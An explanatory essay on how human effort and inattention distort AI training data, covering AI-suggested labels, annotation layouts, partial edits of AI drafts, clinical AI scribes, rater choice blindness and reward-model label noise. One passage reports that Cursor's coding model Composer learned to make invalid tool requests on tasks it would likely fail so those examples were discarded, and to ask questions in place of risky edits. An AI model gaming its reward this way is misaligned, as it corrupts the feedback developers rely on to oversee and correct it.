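Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how people would have labelled the tables on their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared subjective labelling with and without suggestions from a language model, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People adopted many of them, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's.

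Labels from people who have seen AI suggestions make the model look better than it is. When the researchers scored language models against these labels instead of ordinary human labels, F1 rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. If a developer tests an AI against labels people made after seeing its suggestions, the score partly reflects how much the suggestions influenced them.

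Saving effort may not be the main reason annotators agreed with the model's suggestions, since agreeing saved them no time. Someone who is unsure whether a text fits a category may find the suggestion reasonable. Either way, the labels shift toward the model's suggestions.

Beck and colleagues propose, but didn't test, splitting the work between one group that judges the suggestions and another that supplies the missing values. The first group would then have no reason to avoid saying "incorrect", much as grouping filter questions hides the extra work that follows a "yes". The split should raise the number of rejections, but if the pattern in the experiment holds, some of the extra rejections would be of correct figures. The second group would therefore need to be able to restore the AI's value. Someone would also have to read each flagged table again, which would take up to a minute for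 tables like these.

### How screen layout changes labels and models

Effort can also influence labels when there is no suggestion to accept, as in the tweet-labelling experiment mentioned earlier. For that experiment, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 crowdworkers to label 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts and collected three judgments of every tweet in each layout. They then used BERT, a small language model, to train a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, and tested the classifiers on held-out tweets labelled under all five layouts.

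| Layout | Tweets marked offensive | Tweets marked hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
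| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

(Model accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.)

The single screen takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice. Models trained on its labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, though not hate speech. The layout also changed what these models learned to classify as offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their predictions about offensive language agreed with those of the other models at 0.68 to 0.75, while the other models agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

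Satisficing could explain the low counts on the single screen, because a person who has ticked "hate speech" may feel finished and not consider the second label. Kern and colleagues give another possible explanation, that seeing both labels together leads people to overthink the difference between them and treat them as alternatives. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the two labels in reverse order.

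The layouts that took people through all their tweets twice provide some evidence of fatigue. People marked fewer tweets as offensive when that question came in the second round (54.4% instead of 59.0%), and the same was true for hateful tweets (31.8% instead of 33.5%). In a later analysis, summarised in Beck's dissertation, people became slightly less likely to apply either label as they worked through the tweets. Fewer labels aren't necessarily worse, since these tweets have no agreed true answer. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best, and they suggest using several so that a model doesn't learn the quirks of one.

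A labeler's sensitivity to task design is not enough to show that they are saving effort. A follow-up study, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models, including GPT-5.4, on the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Language models have no incentive to finish early or click less, but the design affected their labels more than it had affected people's. The share of tweets marked offensive varied 1.4 times as much between designs as it had for people, and the share marked hateful varied 1.9 times as much, although the two sets of designs were not identical.

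Asking about both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people marked offensive by about 6 percentage points, but it raised the share that language models marked offensive. The increase was 2.7 points when the prompt asked about offensive language first and 1.1 points when it asked about hate speech first. Something specific to people probably lowers their count. For example, they may stop after ticking the first label. Reiter and colleagues didn't train classifiers on the new labels, so they can't tell how much of the models' sensitivity to design would carry over to a classifier. But a developer who replaces crowdworkers with a language model still has to test more than one design, because a layout that makes people apply a label less often can make the model apply it more often.

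## Users editing AI drafts only as far as they need

People who edit an AI system's draft of an email or a clinic note need the text themselves, unlike the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures, but they still stop editing once the text is good enough. A developer who trains on the edited text can't tell how much more they would have changed if editing took no effort.

### An edit that stops short

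In this invented example, a single number describes how much detail a draft gives. The user wants 10, and the AI system writes 4. The user's loss is half the squared distance from 10, so the first draft has a loss of 18. Editing takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2 for each unit moved. At 4, a small edit towards 10 reduces the loss by about three times the effort it takes. At 8, the reduction only equals the effort, so the user stops there and accepts a remaining loss of 2.

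If the developer trains the system to imitate the edit, the next draft is 8. The user has no reason to change it, so the system never receives another correction. The user would also leave any other draft between 8 and 12 unchanged.

Now suppose the effort of editing equals the square of the distance moved. The user moves the first draft from 4 to 6 and the next from 6 to 7.33, closing a third of the remaining gap each time.

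| Round | Draft if editing costs 2 per unit | Draft if editing costs the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.22 |
| 6 | 8 | 9.21 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.84 |

The second user makes a smaller first edit but gets better drafts from the fourth round onwards. When effort grows with the square of an edit's size, a tiny change takes almost no effort, so it is worth making one as long as anything is wrong. Effort of this kind only slows learning down. When each unit of change takes the same effort, small edits stop being worthwhile before the draft is fully right, so learning stops short of what the user wants.

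Editing can also take a fixed amount of effort, such as opening the document and finding the right place. If that effort counts as 2 and editing takes no other effort, a user who wants 10 changes a draft at 4 straight to 10, but again leaves alone any draft between 8 and 12. The system can then learn exactly what the user wants from an edited draft, but only that the draft was close if the user leaves it alone.

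### When small improvements are enough

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, worked out when a system can learn from partial improvements. In coactive learning, the system presents something, such as a page of search results, and the user returns a slightly better version. The system never sees the best version or a score. In the simplest case, every edit has to satisfy

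value of edit − value of draft ≥ α × (value of best version − value of draft)

where α is a fixed fraction above 0 and no greater than 1. The user with the squared cost meets this condition. Each edit removes a third of the distance, and therefore five ninths of the loss, however good the draft already is. The user who pays 2 per unit removes 89% of the loss with the first edit and none of it after that.

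The system scores each possible output by a weighted sum of its features and presents the one with the highest score. To learn from an edit, it adds the features of the edited version to its weights and subtracts those of the draft. If the user adds two bullet points, the weight on bullet points rises by two.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds, the average loss compared with the best version is at most

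average shortfall / α + 2RW / (α√T)

Here R limits the size of the features, W is the length of the user's true weight vector, and the shortfall is the amount by which an edit misses the condition. If every edit meets the condition, the first term is zero and the second shrinks towards zero with more rounds. Smaller edits mean a smaller α. Halving α doubles the bound, and it takes four times as many rounds to offset that increase. For the user stuck at 8, the condition requires a gain of 2α in each round, but the user makes none. The first term is then 2 in every such round, which equals the user's actual loss, and more rounds don't reduce it.

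Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether ordinary behaviour gives usable improvements. They took records of 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions, and moved the results a student clicked to the top of the list. By five assessors' rankings, the new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The clicks were still informative when the researchers reversed Google's top ten results. But clicking a result takes hardly any effort, so the study can't show that people who have to rewrite a paragraph will keep improving it.

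Some experts can't produce the best version even with unlimited patience. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) extended the theory to problems where an expert can only make small local improvements. They measured the expert's effort over time, and the simple learning rule was quite effective in their tests.

### Effort in a robot's model of a person

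Roboticists faced the same problem with people who push a robot arm. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path, so the person has to push again. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that a push is information about how the robot should do its task.

The longer account by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. The person wants to maximise

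value of how the robot does the task − λ × (size of the push)²

where λ is a positive constant. The first part is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and angle, and the robot doesn't know the weights. It learns them by a rule that the paper compares to coactive learning. With the effort term in the model, a robot need not take a small push to mean that the person wants only a small change.

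This is the case that converges, because the effort term is squared. In the model, a very light push counts as almost no effort, so a person always has some reason to push if the mug is too high. But someone who has to get up from a chair first may decide that the mug is low enough, and a robot using this model would then underestimate how low the person wants it.

When people correct a robot arm with seven joints by pushing it, they also change things by accident. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a version of the learning method that learns only about the feature most closely related to the push. Similarly, someone who rewrites a sentence to fix a date may change its tone without meaning to.

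A series of corrections can reveal more than any single correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) models people as trading off an immediate improvement against the robot's long-term performance. In its experiments, people conveyed their aims best when the robot treated their corrections as a sequence. This can help with the squared-cost user, whose edits to 6, 7.33 and 8.22 shrink by a third each time. A developer who sees the pattern can calculate that the user is heading for 10.

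### Three ways to train on one edit

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that each edit offers three kinds of feedback. The edited text can be a target for supervised fine-tuning. It can also be paired with the draft as the preferred version, which suits DPO. Finally, the system can learn to minimise the amount of editing.

Suppose a user edits a draft, moving it from 4 to 8 on some scale. A system that imitates the edited version learns to write 8. A system that treats the edit as a preference learns only that 8 is better than 4, so 10 might be better still. A system that sees only the size of the edit learns that the draft was 4 units away from something acceptable, but not in which direction.

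To prove when each method works, Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about users. The first is that if text B is better than text A, people edit A into B more often than B into A, by a ratio that depends on how much better B is. This makes the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The second is that a user has at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best response in a single edit.

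The second assumption rules out drafts that stay stuck. If γ is above zero, each round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the remaining distance between the mix of texts and the ideal mix. With a γ of 0.1, at most 35% of the original distance remains after ten rounds in which users edit the previous round's output. For a user who leaves every draft at 8, γ is zero, and the result does not guarantee any progress.

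The paper also defines the ideal system by how little people edit its drafts, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the example, people edit neither 8 nor 10, so the two drafts count as equal on editing. A system that minimises editing learns to write drafts that people leave alone, which may still fall short of what they want.

In theory, the three methods have different weaknesses. Supervised fine-tuning copies the faults that users didn't fix, which can leave an error that more data won't remove. The upper bound on this error grows as γ falls. The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on the size of γ, but it requires training pairs that cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. Learning from costs needs the least data when a simple formula can predict how much people will edit. Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods but not the third, which they found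 hard to implement.

### Simulated users who fix everything or only some things

The tests used two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. Each type of source document had a hidden list of preferences. Summaries of Wikipedia pages, for example, had to be brief and use bullet points with parallel structure. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user and edited drafts from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A "strong" user edited the draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user edited it to satisfy only some of the preferences, picked at random each time.

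The team collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with each kind of user and trained models on the edits. They then tested every model on 200 new tasks with a strong user. The score is the number of words the user inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better and a score can exceed 1.

| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
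|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several models, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, supervised fine-tuning nearly halved the editing when it used strong users' edits, but had almost no effect when it used weak users' edits. One possible reason is that the models always generated the most probable next word. If weak users fix a fault in 40% of drafts, the most probable version still has the fault. DPO avoids this problem in principle, because when a user leaves the fault in place, both the draft and the edited version contain it, so that pair doesn't count against the fix.

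The evidence that DPO copes better with weak users is mixed. On summaries, DPO scored 0.83 and supervised fine-tuning scored 0.93, but the latter score varied by about 0.19 between three runs. In a test of the same models with a different language model as the user, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.77 and DPO 0.78. On emails, DPO did better in both tests.

DPO also did worse than no training when it learned from strong users' summaries. Its models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team had to trim the repetition from the outputs. This instability may explain some of the bad score, in which case the score is weak evidence about learning from edits in general.

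Training one model on both objectives gave the best summaries by far, but it did not improve emails when the edits came from weak users. The other combined method shows users drafts from this joint model and from the separately trained models, and gradually favours the model whose drafts they edit least. It was never the best method, but its largest gap to the best was only about 0.16, the same as for the joint model, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for DPO.

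Combining methods didn't make up for incomplete edits. Summaries from the best model needed 0.21 edits per word when it was trained on strong users' edits and 0.36 when it was trained on weak users' edits.

These weak users are more like the user whose drafts slowly approach 10 than the one who stops at 8. They chose at random what to fix, so the data contained many examples of every preference. A real person in a hurry probably skips the same things each time. If someone always corrects a wrong name but never trims a long closing, the system gets no example of a trimmed closing, whichever training method the developer uses.

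The simulated users also don't get tired or have anything else to do. Before training, they changed nearly as many words as each summary contained, which few people would do by hand. The test always used a strong user, who would expose any fault the training had missed. A developer with a live product sees only the edits of ordinary users, so a system that had learned to write 8 would look successful. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

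### Reading silence as approval

The tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 played the user, first checking whether each draft met the hidden preferences and editing it only if it didn't. The team added the check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, even good ones. An unedited draft in this benchmark therefore means that the user checked it and was satisfied. Developers can't assume this about people, since survey respondents and crowdworkers tend to do too little.

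Gao and colleagues also built a system, CIPHER, that learns from edits without retraining the model. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points". CIPHER stores this description and uses it for similar documents later. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it used for that draft, assuming the draft was about right. The team also chose this approach because a language model asked to explain an empty edit would describe the user as having no preferences.

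CIPHER can preserve a mistake when a busy user doesn't correct it. It starts with a blank description of the user's preferences. If the user sends the first few drafts unchanged, CIPHER stores the blank description as though it had worked, and may reuse it for similar documents until the user makes a larger edit.

Training methods also differ in how they treat an unedited draft:

- Supervised fine-tuning makes the draft more likely in future, just as it would for a text that the user had carefully perfected.
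- DPO learns nothing from it, because the two halves of the pair are identical.
- A cost model records a cost of zero, the best possible score.

A developer could instead drop unedited drafts from the data. Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest this for searches where the user clicks only the top result or nothing, which were about a quarter of the queries in their study. Dropping unedited drafts removes real approval along with false approval, and the system then learns mostly from drafts that people disliked. It also doesn't help a system stuck at 8, because every draft at 8 is dropped and the remaining data doesn't move the system towards 10.

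Dropping examples from training can create a loophole when a system can influence which ones the developer drops. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

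Composer's reward depended partly on the code changes it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. So it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Jackson and colleagues report that it would have made far fewer edits if they had not noticed this and altered the reward.

### How much people edit in practice

Medicine provides some of the best field data because many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 volunteer doctors at a Californian health system who produced 7,545 notes in two months. Among the 960 notes with editing figures, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and 14.9% of notes had no changes.

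The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found none in 68%, but 5.3% had an error that could have done serious harm, such as a wrong dose or a diagnosis the patient didn't have. The two samples overlap only partly, if at all, so we can't tell whether the unedited notes were the ones without errors. If doctors had left notes unedited regardless of errors, about eight of the 143 unedited notes would have contained a serious error.

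The figures also suggest that doctors edit many notes they would rate as free of errors. They edited 85% of notes, although only about a third of the rated drafts had a fault. The samples would have to differ greatly to explain this gap otherwise.

Doctors varied widely in how much they edited, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. A doctor who changes little may get better drafts, have lower standards or have less time, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Taylor and colleagues suggest that health systems monitor the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes, since a change could be an early sign that doctors are reviewing notes less carefully.

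In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit the drafts. Seventeen mentioned correcting errors, but 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 wanted the note to look more professional or be quicker to read. Some added details that an insurer would want. Others changed a definite diagnosis to a "likely" one, partly because the evidence was uncertain and partly to protect themselves if the diagnosis proved wrong. A system that learns from these edits will learn to satisfy insurers and lawyers as well as to describe the patient.

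Clinicians also used only the sections of an AI-drafted note that they trusted. If they never insert a section because its drafts are usually bad, the developer receives no edits to it and so gets the least feedback on the worst drafts.

People may find it easier to add to a draft than to cut it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors who used a scribe for 248 notes added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. Doctors know what a draft has left out because they were in the room, but they have to read it closely to find a sentence that shouldn't be there. The drafts may also have contained little that needed cutting. Guo and colleagues report the opposite at their hospital, where clinicians complained of wordy drafts and an earlier analysis found that the final notes were slightly shorter than the drafts.

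An unused draft can be as ambiguous as an unedited one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. They used 19.4% of the drafts, but 80% of the messages received no reply. A developer who counted every unused draft as a rejection would mostly be counting messages that nobody answered.

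When clinicians use these drafts, they nearly always edit them first, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. The edits can be partial, as in one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, where a doctor kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another example, a doctor replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. The second doctor clearly wanted something shorter, but the first may have liked the opening paragraph or just not minded it.

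### Checking what people keep

Software developers leave a longer record, because they often return to code after accepting it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first designed its coding assistant, Copilot, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. It found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. A later model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%.

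Cursor uses a similar measure. Jackson and colleagues report that training on users' responses made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to persist in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Retention is better evidence than acceptance, because someone can accept a suggestion in a second without reading it, while code that stays in a project has usually had to run. But retention doesn't show that the user was satisfied, since clumsy code that works may survive because nobody wants to rewrite it. The measure can also reward length, since a longer suggestion has more characters to retain. GitHub reports that an early version of its training produced overlong completions padded with comments, and that it had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

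### Getting a stuck system to improve

The simplest fix is to make editing easier. In the first example, halving the effort per unit of editing to 1 moves the stopping point from 8 to 9 and cuts the lasting loss from 2 to 0.5. The clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues asked for tools that would do this, such as a length setting and a way to request a change to a sentence instead of making it by hand.

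A developer can also let one correction improve many drafts. CIPHER's descriptions are in plain language, so a user could change "formal" to "informal" once rather than fix the tone of every email. Ordinary edits are also worth more to users who know that the system learns from them. If the user in the example expects the next 19 drafts to copy the edited one, editing up to 9.9 is worth the effort. Users who don't know that the system learns, or don't expect to use the product again, will still stop at 8.

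If people won't edit further, the developer can vary the drafts to estimate what they want. A user for whom each unit of editing takes 2 units of effort lengthens a draft from 4 to 8, and would cut an overlong one from 16 to 12. The midpoint of the two stopping points is 10, which is what the user wants. The method assumes that adding and cutting take equal effort, which may not be true for doctors like those in the emergency department. If cutting takes only 1 unit of effort, the second edit stops at 11 and the midpoint is 9.5, which is still much closer to 10 than 8 is. A company could try this with emails, but a deliberately bad clinic note could harm a patient.

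A safer check is to have careful editors correct a random sample of the drafts that users left alone. If the editors change almost nothing, the developer can treat a lack of edits as approval for that kind of draft. If they find serious errors in 5% of the sample, the rate doctors found in AI-written notes before editing, then users are missing those errors, and training on the unedited drafts would teach the system to repeat them.

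## Raters who miss a swapped choice, and reward models trained on bad labels

A rater who chooses between two answers leaves no record beyond the choice itself, whereas a user's edits to a draft show some of what they wanted to change. A developer who trains on the choice assumes that the rater meant it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices by showing them an answer they had rejected and telling them they had picked it.

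### Defending the rejected answer

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked each of them to pick the better answer in 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between answers, collected by the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the 20 choices, Wu showed participants a single answer on a new page, told them they had picked it and asked why. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or the labels A and B, so participants could notice the swap only if they remembered which answer they had picked.

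Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182 (91%) pass. One participant, judging answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose an explanation that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Psychologists use the term choice blindness for failing to notice that one's choice has been swapped. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then used a card trick to swap the photographs. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people did not comment on 87% of those swaps at the time, and that 70% were still undetected after the experiment.

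Wu's sample is small, and the 18 objections came from only 11 people. The published margin of error, 86 to 94%, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent. Professional raters might notice more swaps than online volunteers, particularly if their software keeps both answers on the screen.

The 91% also doesn't measure how many labels were wrong, because participants clicked on an answer before Wu swapped it, and a developer would have recorded that original choice. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and stay silent corrupt the training data as much as people who miss it, but this would be true only if the labelling software itself swapped answers. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how much thought people put into a choice and how firmly they hold it.

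### Low effort, weak memory or no firm preference

Wu used AI models to sort the written reasons and checked the results by hand. For 69 of the 182 unreported swaps, the reasons fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, and for 42 they fitted the answer swapped in for it. The other 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either.

Weak memory can't explain the 69 cases in which people described their original choice. It also didn't explain the missed changes in an earlier experiment, reported in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014). The researchers asked 88 people to rate faces from 1 to 10, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants noticed about 41% of the changes. When later asked for their original ratings, they remembered them exactly in 43%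 of the cases they had missed and 52% of those they had noticed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating in only about 3% of cases.

Some people notice a swap and don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs, because pupils widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, though the question may have prompted some of them. Wu admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, who had a reason to go along with the swap, just as survey respondents sometimes give a safe answer.

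Low effort could explain many of the written reasons. Someone who barely reads the page can still describe the answer they remember choosing, or write something vague. Wu found that the reasons for unreported swaps were as long as those for genuine choices and took as long to write. So people didn't rush the swapped pages in particular, but they may have put little effort into both kinds.

The 42 written reasons that fitted the swapped answer are the best evidence that participants lacked a strong preference, since someone who strongly preferred one answer would find it hard to praise the other. Many of the pairs probably gave people little reason to prefer either answer. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Wu allowed pairs in which the two texts differed by little more than a tenth of their characters. Grassi and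 colleagues found that the similarity of the two options strongly affected how many swaps people detected.

Asking for a preference twice tests it more directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge pairs from the same Anthropic dataset. The students scored each answer separately and, at another time, compared the two answers directly. A student's two judgments matched in 60% of cases and contradicted each other in 12%. In the rest, the student had no preference on one of the two occasions. When two students compared the same pair, they contradicted each other in 19% of cases.

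People also sometimes change their choices when asked exactly the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if people picked the answer they really preferred 80% of the time, because they would pick it twice in 64% of cases and pick the other answer twice in 4%. People repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

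Most raters therefore seem to have weak preferences that some of their clicks don't reflect. Wu's experiment can't separate a weak preference from a lack of effort. Asking raters to choose again after a missed swap, with both answers in view, would help, because a rater who had only skimmed the page would probably return to their original choice.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu reversed the recorded choice in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained separate reward models on each version, using the language models DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). All were tested on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

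There were two main measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. The reward margin is how much higher that score is on average. Wu estimates that the margin halves when 16% of labels are flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy, which started at about 67%, changed much less until half the labels were wrong:

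| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The margin falls before accuracy does because random errors shrink the gap between two scores without reversing it, as in the earlier example of raters who choose at random. If the better answer starts with a lead of 3, flipping 10% of the labels cuts the lead to 1.8, and flipping 30% cuts it to about 0.8. Accuracy suffers only when the share of flipped labels approaches 50% and the lead disappears.

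Smaller margins do little harm if they all shrink in proportion, because the developer can weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model and get the same chatbot. The changes in order, shown in the last column of the table, are more worrying. With 10% of labels flipped, 11% of test pairs changed order, but accuracy hardly moved because about 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on clean labels would probably also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels may not have caused all of these changes.

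Raters who guess are right half the time, so a third of them would have to guess on every pair to flip 16% of the labels, and two thirds to flip 33%. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which a reward model stayed competitive after researchers replaced a quarter of its labels with random ones. But the labels Wu started with already contained errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time, and Wu estimates from this that 10 to 15% of the original labels were noise. If we count those, roughly a quarter of all labels were wrong when the smaller model's margin halved.

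Developers may also struggle to recognise the problem. Wu's statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they needed either a model trained on clean labels or several training runs to compare. Real test sets also contain the same kinds of errors as the training data. If 30% of the test labels had been flipped too, the smaller model's measured accuracy would have been about 55%, and a developer couldn't have told whether the labels were bad or the pairs were hard.

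### Errors on close pairs

Raters are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others, so Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward margins left most of the signal intact, but flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. In the smaller model, flipping the smallest-margin pairs changed the order of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% when Wu flipped half of all labels at random.

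Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to learning. A correct label barely changes the model's scores when they are already far apart in the right order, while a label on a close pair changes them with about half the maximum strength. This explains why flipping the labels on close pairs did damage, but not why flipping clear pairs did so little, since a wrong label on a clear pair has the strongest effect on the scores. A small margin may also mean that the model missed a large difference, as with the hidden differences in chatbot votes. Repeating the experiment with pairs that careful people had judged to be close would be useful.

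The selective test doesn't represent raters who guess on hard pairs, because they would get half of them right and their errors would largely cancel. Raters would reverse nearly every close pair only if they shared a shortcut that favors the worse answer, such as picking the more fluent answer when the better one is clumsily written. If hurried raters share such a shortcut, an error rate that would be tolerable if the errors were random could ruin a reward model.

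### How random errors make scores follow length

Longer answers tended to get higher scores even from the model trained on clean labels, and random label errors generally strengthened this tendency. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels were effectively random, the scores were so compressed that the ordinary correlation fell to 0.15, but the model still partly ranked answers by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

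Random labels don't favour long answers, so a reward model's preference for them must come from the model or its training method. Built-in tendencies like this affect the scores more when the labels contain less information about quality. Raters who guess can therefore leave the developer with a reward model that prefers long answers, even if they have no bias themselves.

### Why the scores keep rising

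Wu tested how corrupted reward models affect a chatbot's answers using best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted model picked from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64 answers, and Wu scored the picks with the clean model.

When the clean model made the selection, its score for the chosen answer rose by 0.335. When corrupted models made the selection, the gain in the clean model's score shrank as more of the training labels were flipped, and at 50% the selection was effectively no better than picking an answer at random. But every corrupted model's own scores rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from.

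This happens because the highest of many scores is usually higher than the highest of a few, whatever the scores measure. If a reward model gave each answer a random number between 0 and 100, the highest score would average 50 with one answer, 80 with four and 98.5 with 64. A developer who watched only these scores would think the answers were improving rapidly when they weren't. To check for real improvement, the developer needs a judgment that wasn't used to select the answers, such as a careful comparison by people who didn't label the training data.

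The clean model is an imperfect stand-in for such people, since it learned from the same dataset and agrees with only about 67% of the labels in it. The test measures how far the corrupted models depart from the clean one, which is only indirect evidence of whether users would like the answers less. Wu also didn't train a chatbot on the corrupted scores, and doing so could increase the damage.

### Removing inconsistent raters

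A developer could try to remove unreliable raters before training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such raters in two public datasets. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

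The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming one on the spot. In the second group, one person was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the one time and evasive the other. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. They selected only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how common such ratings are.

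The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful it would be for an AI to help with each of 150 requests. The researchers had already excluded eight people who failed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

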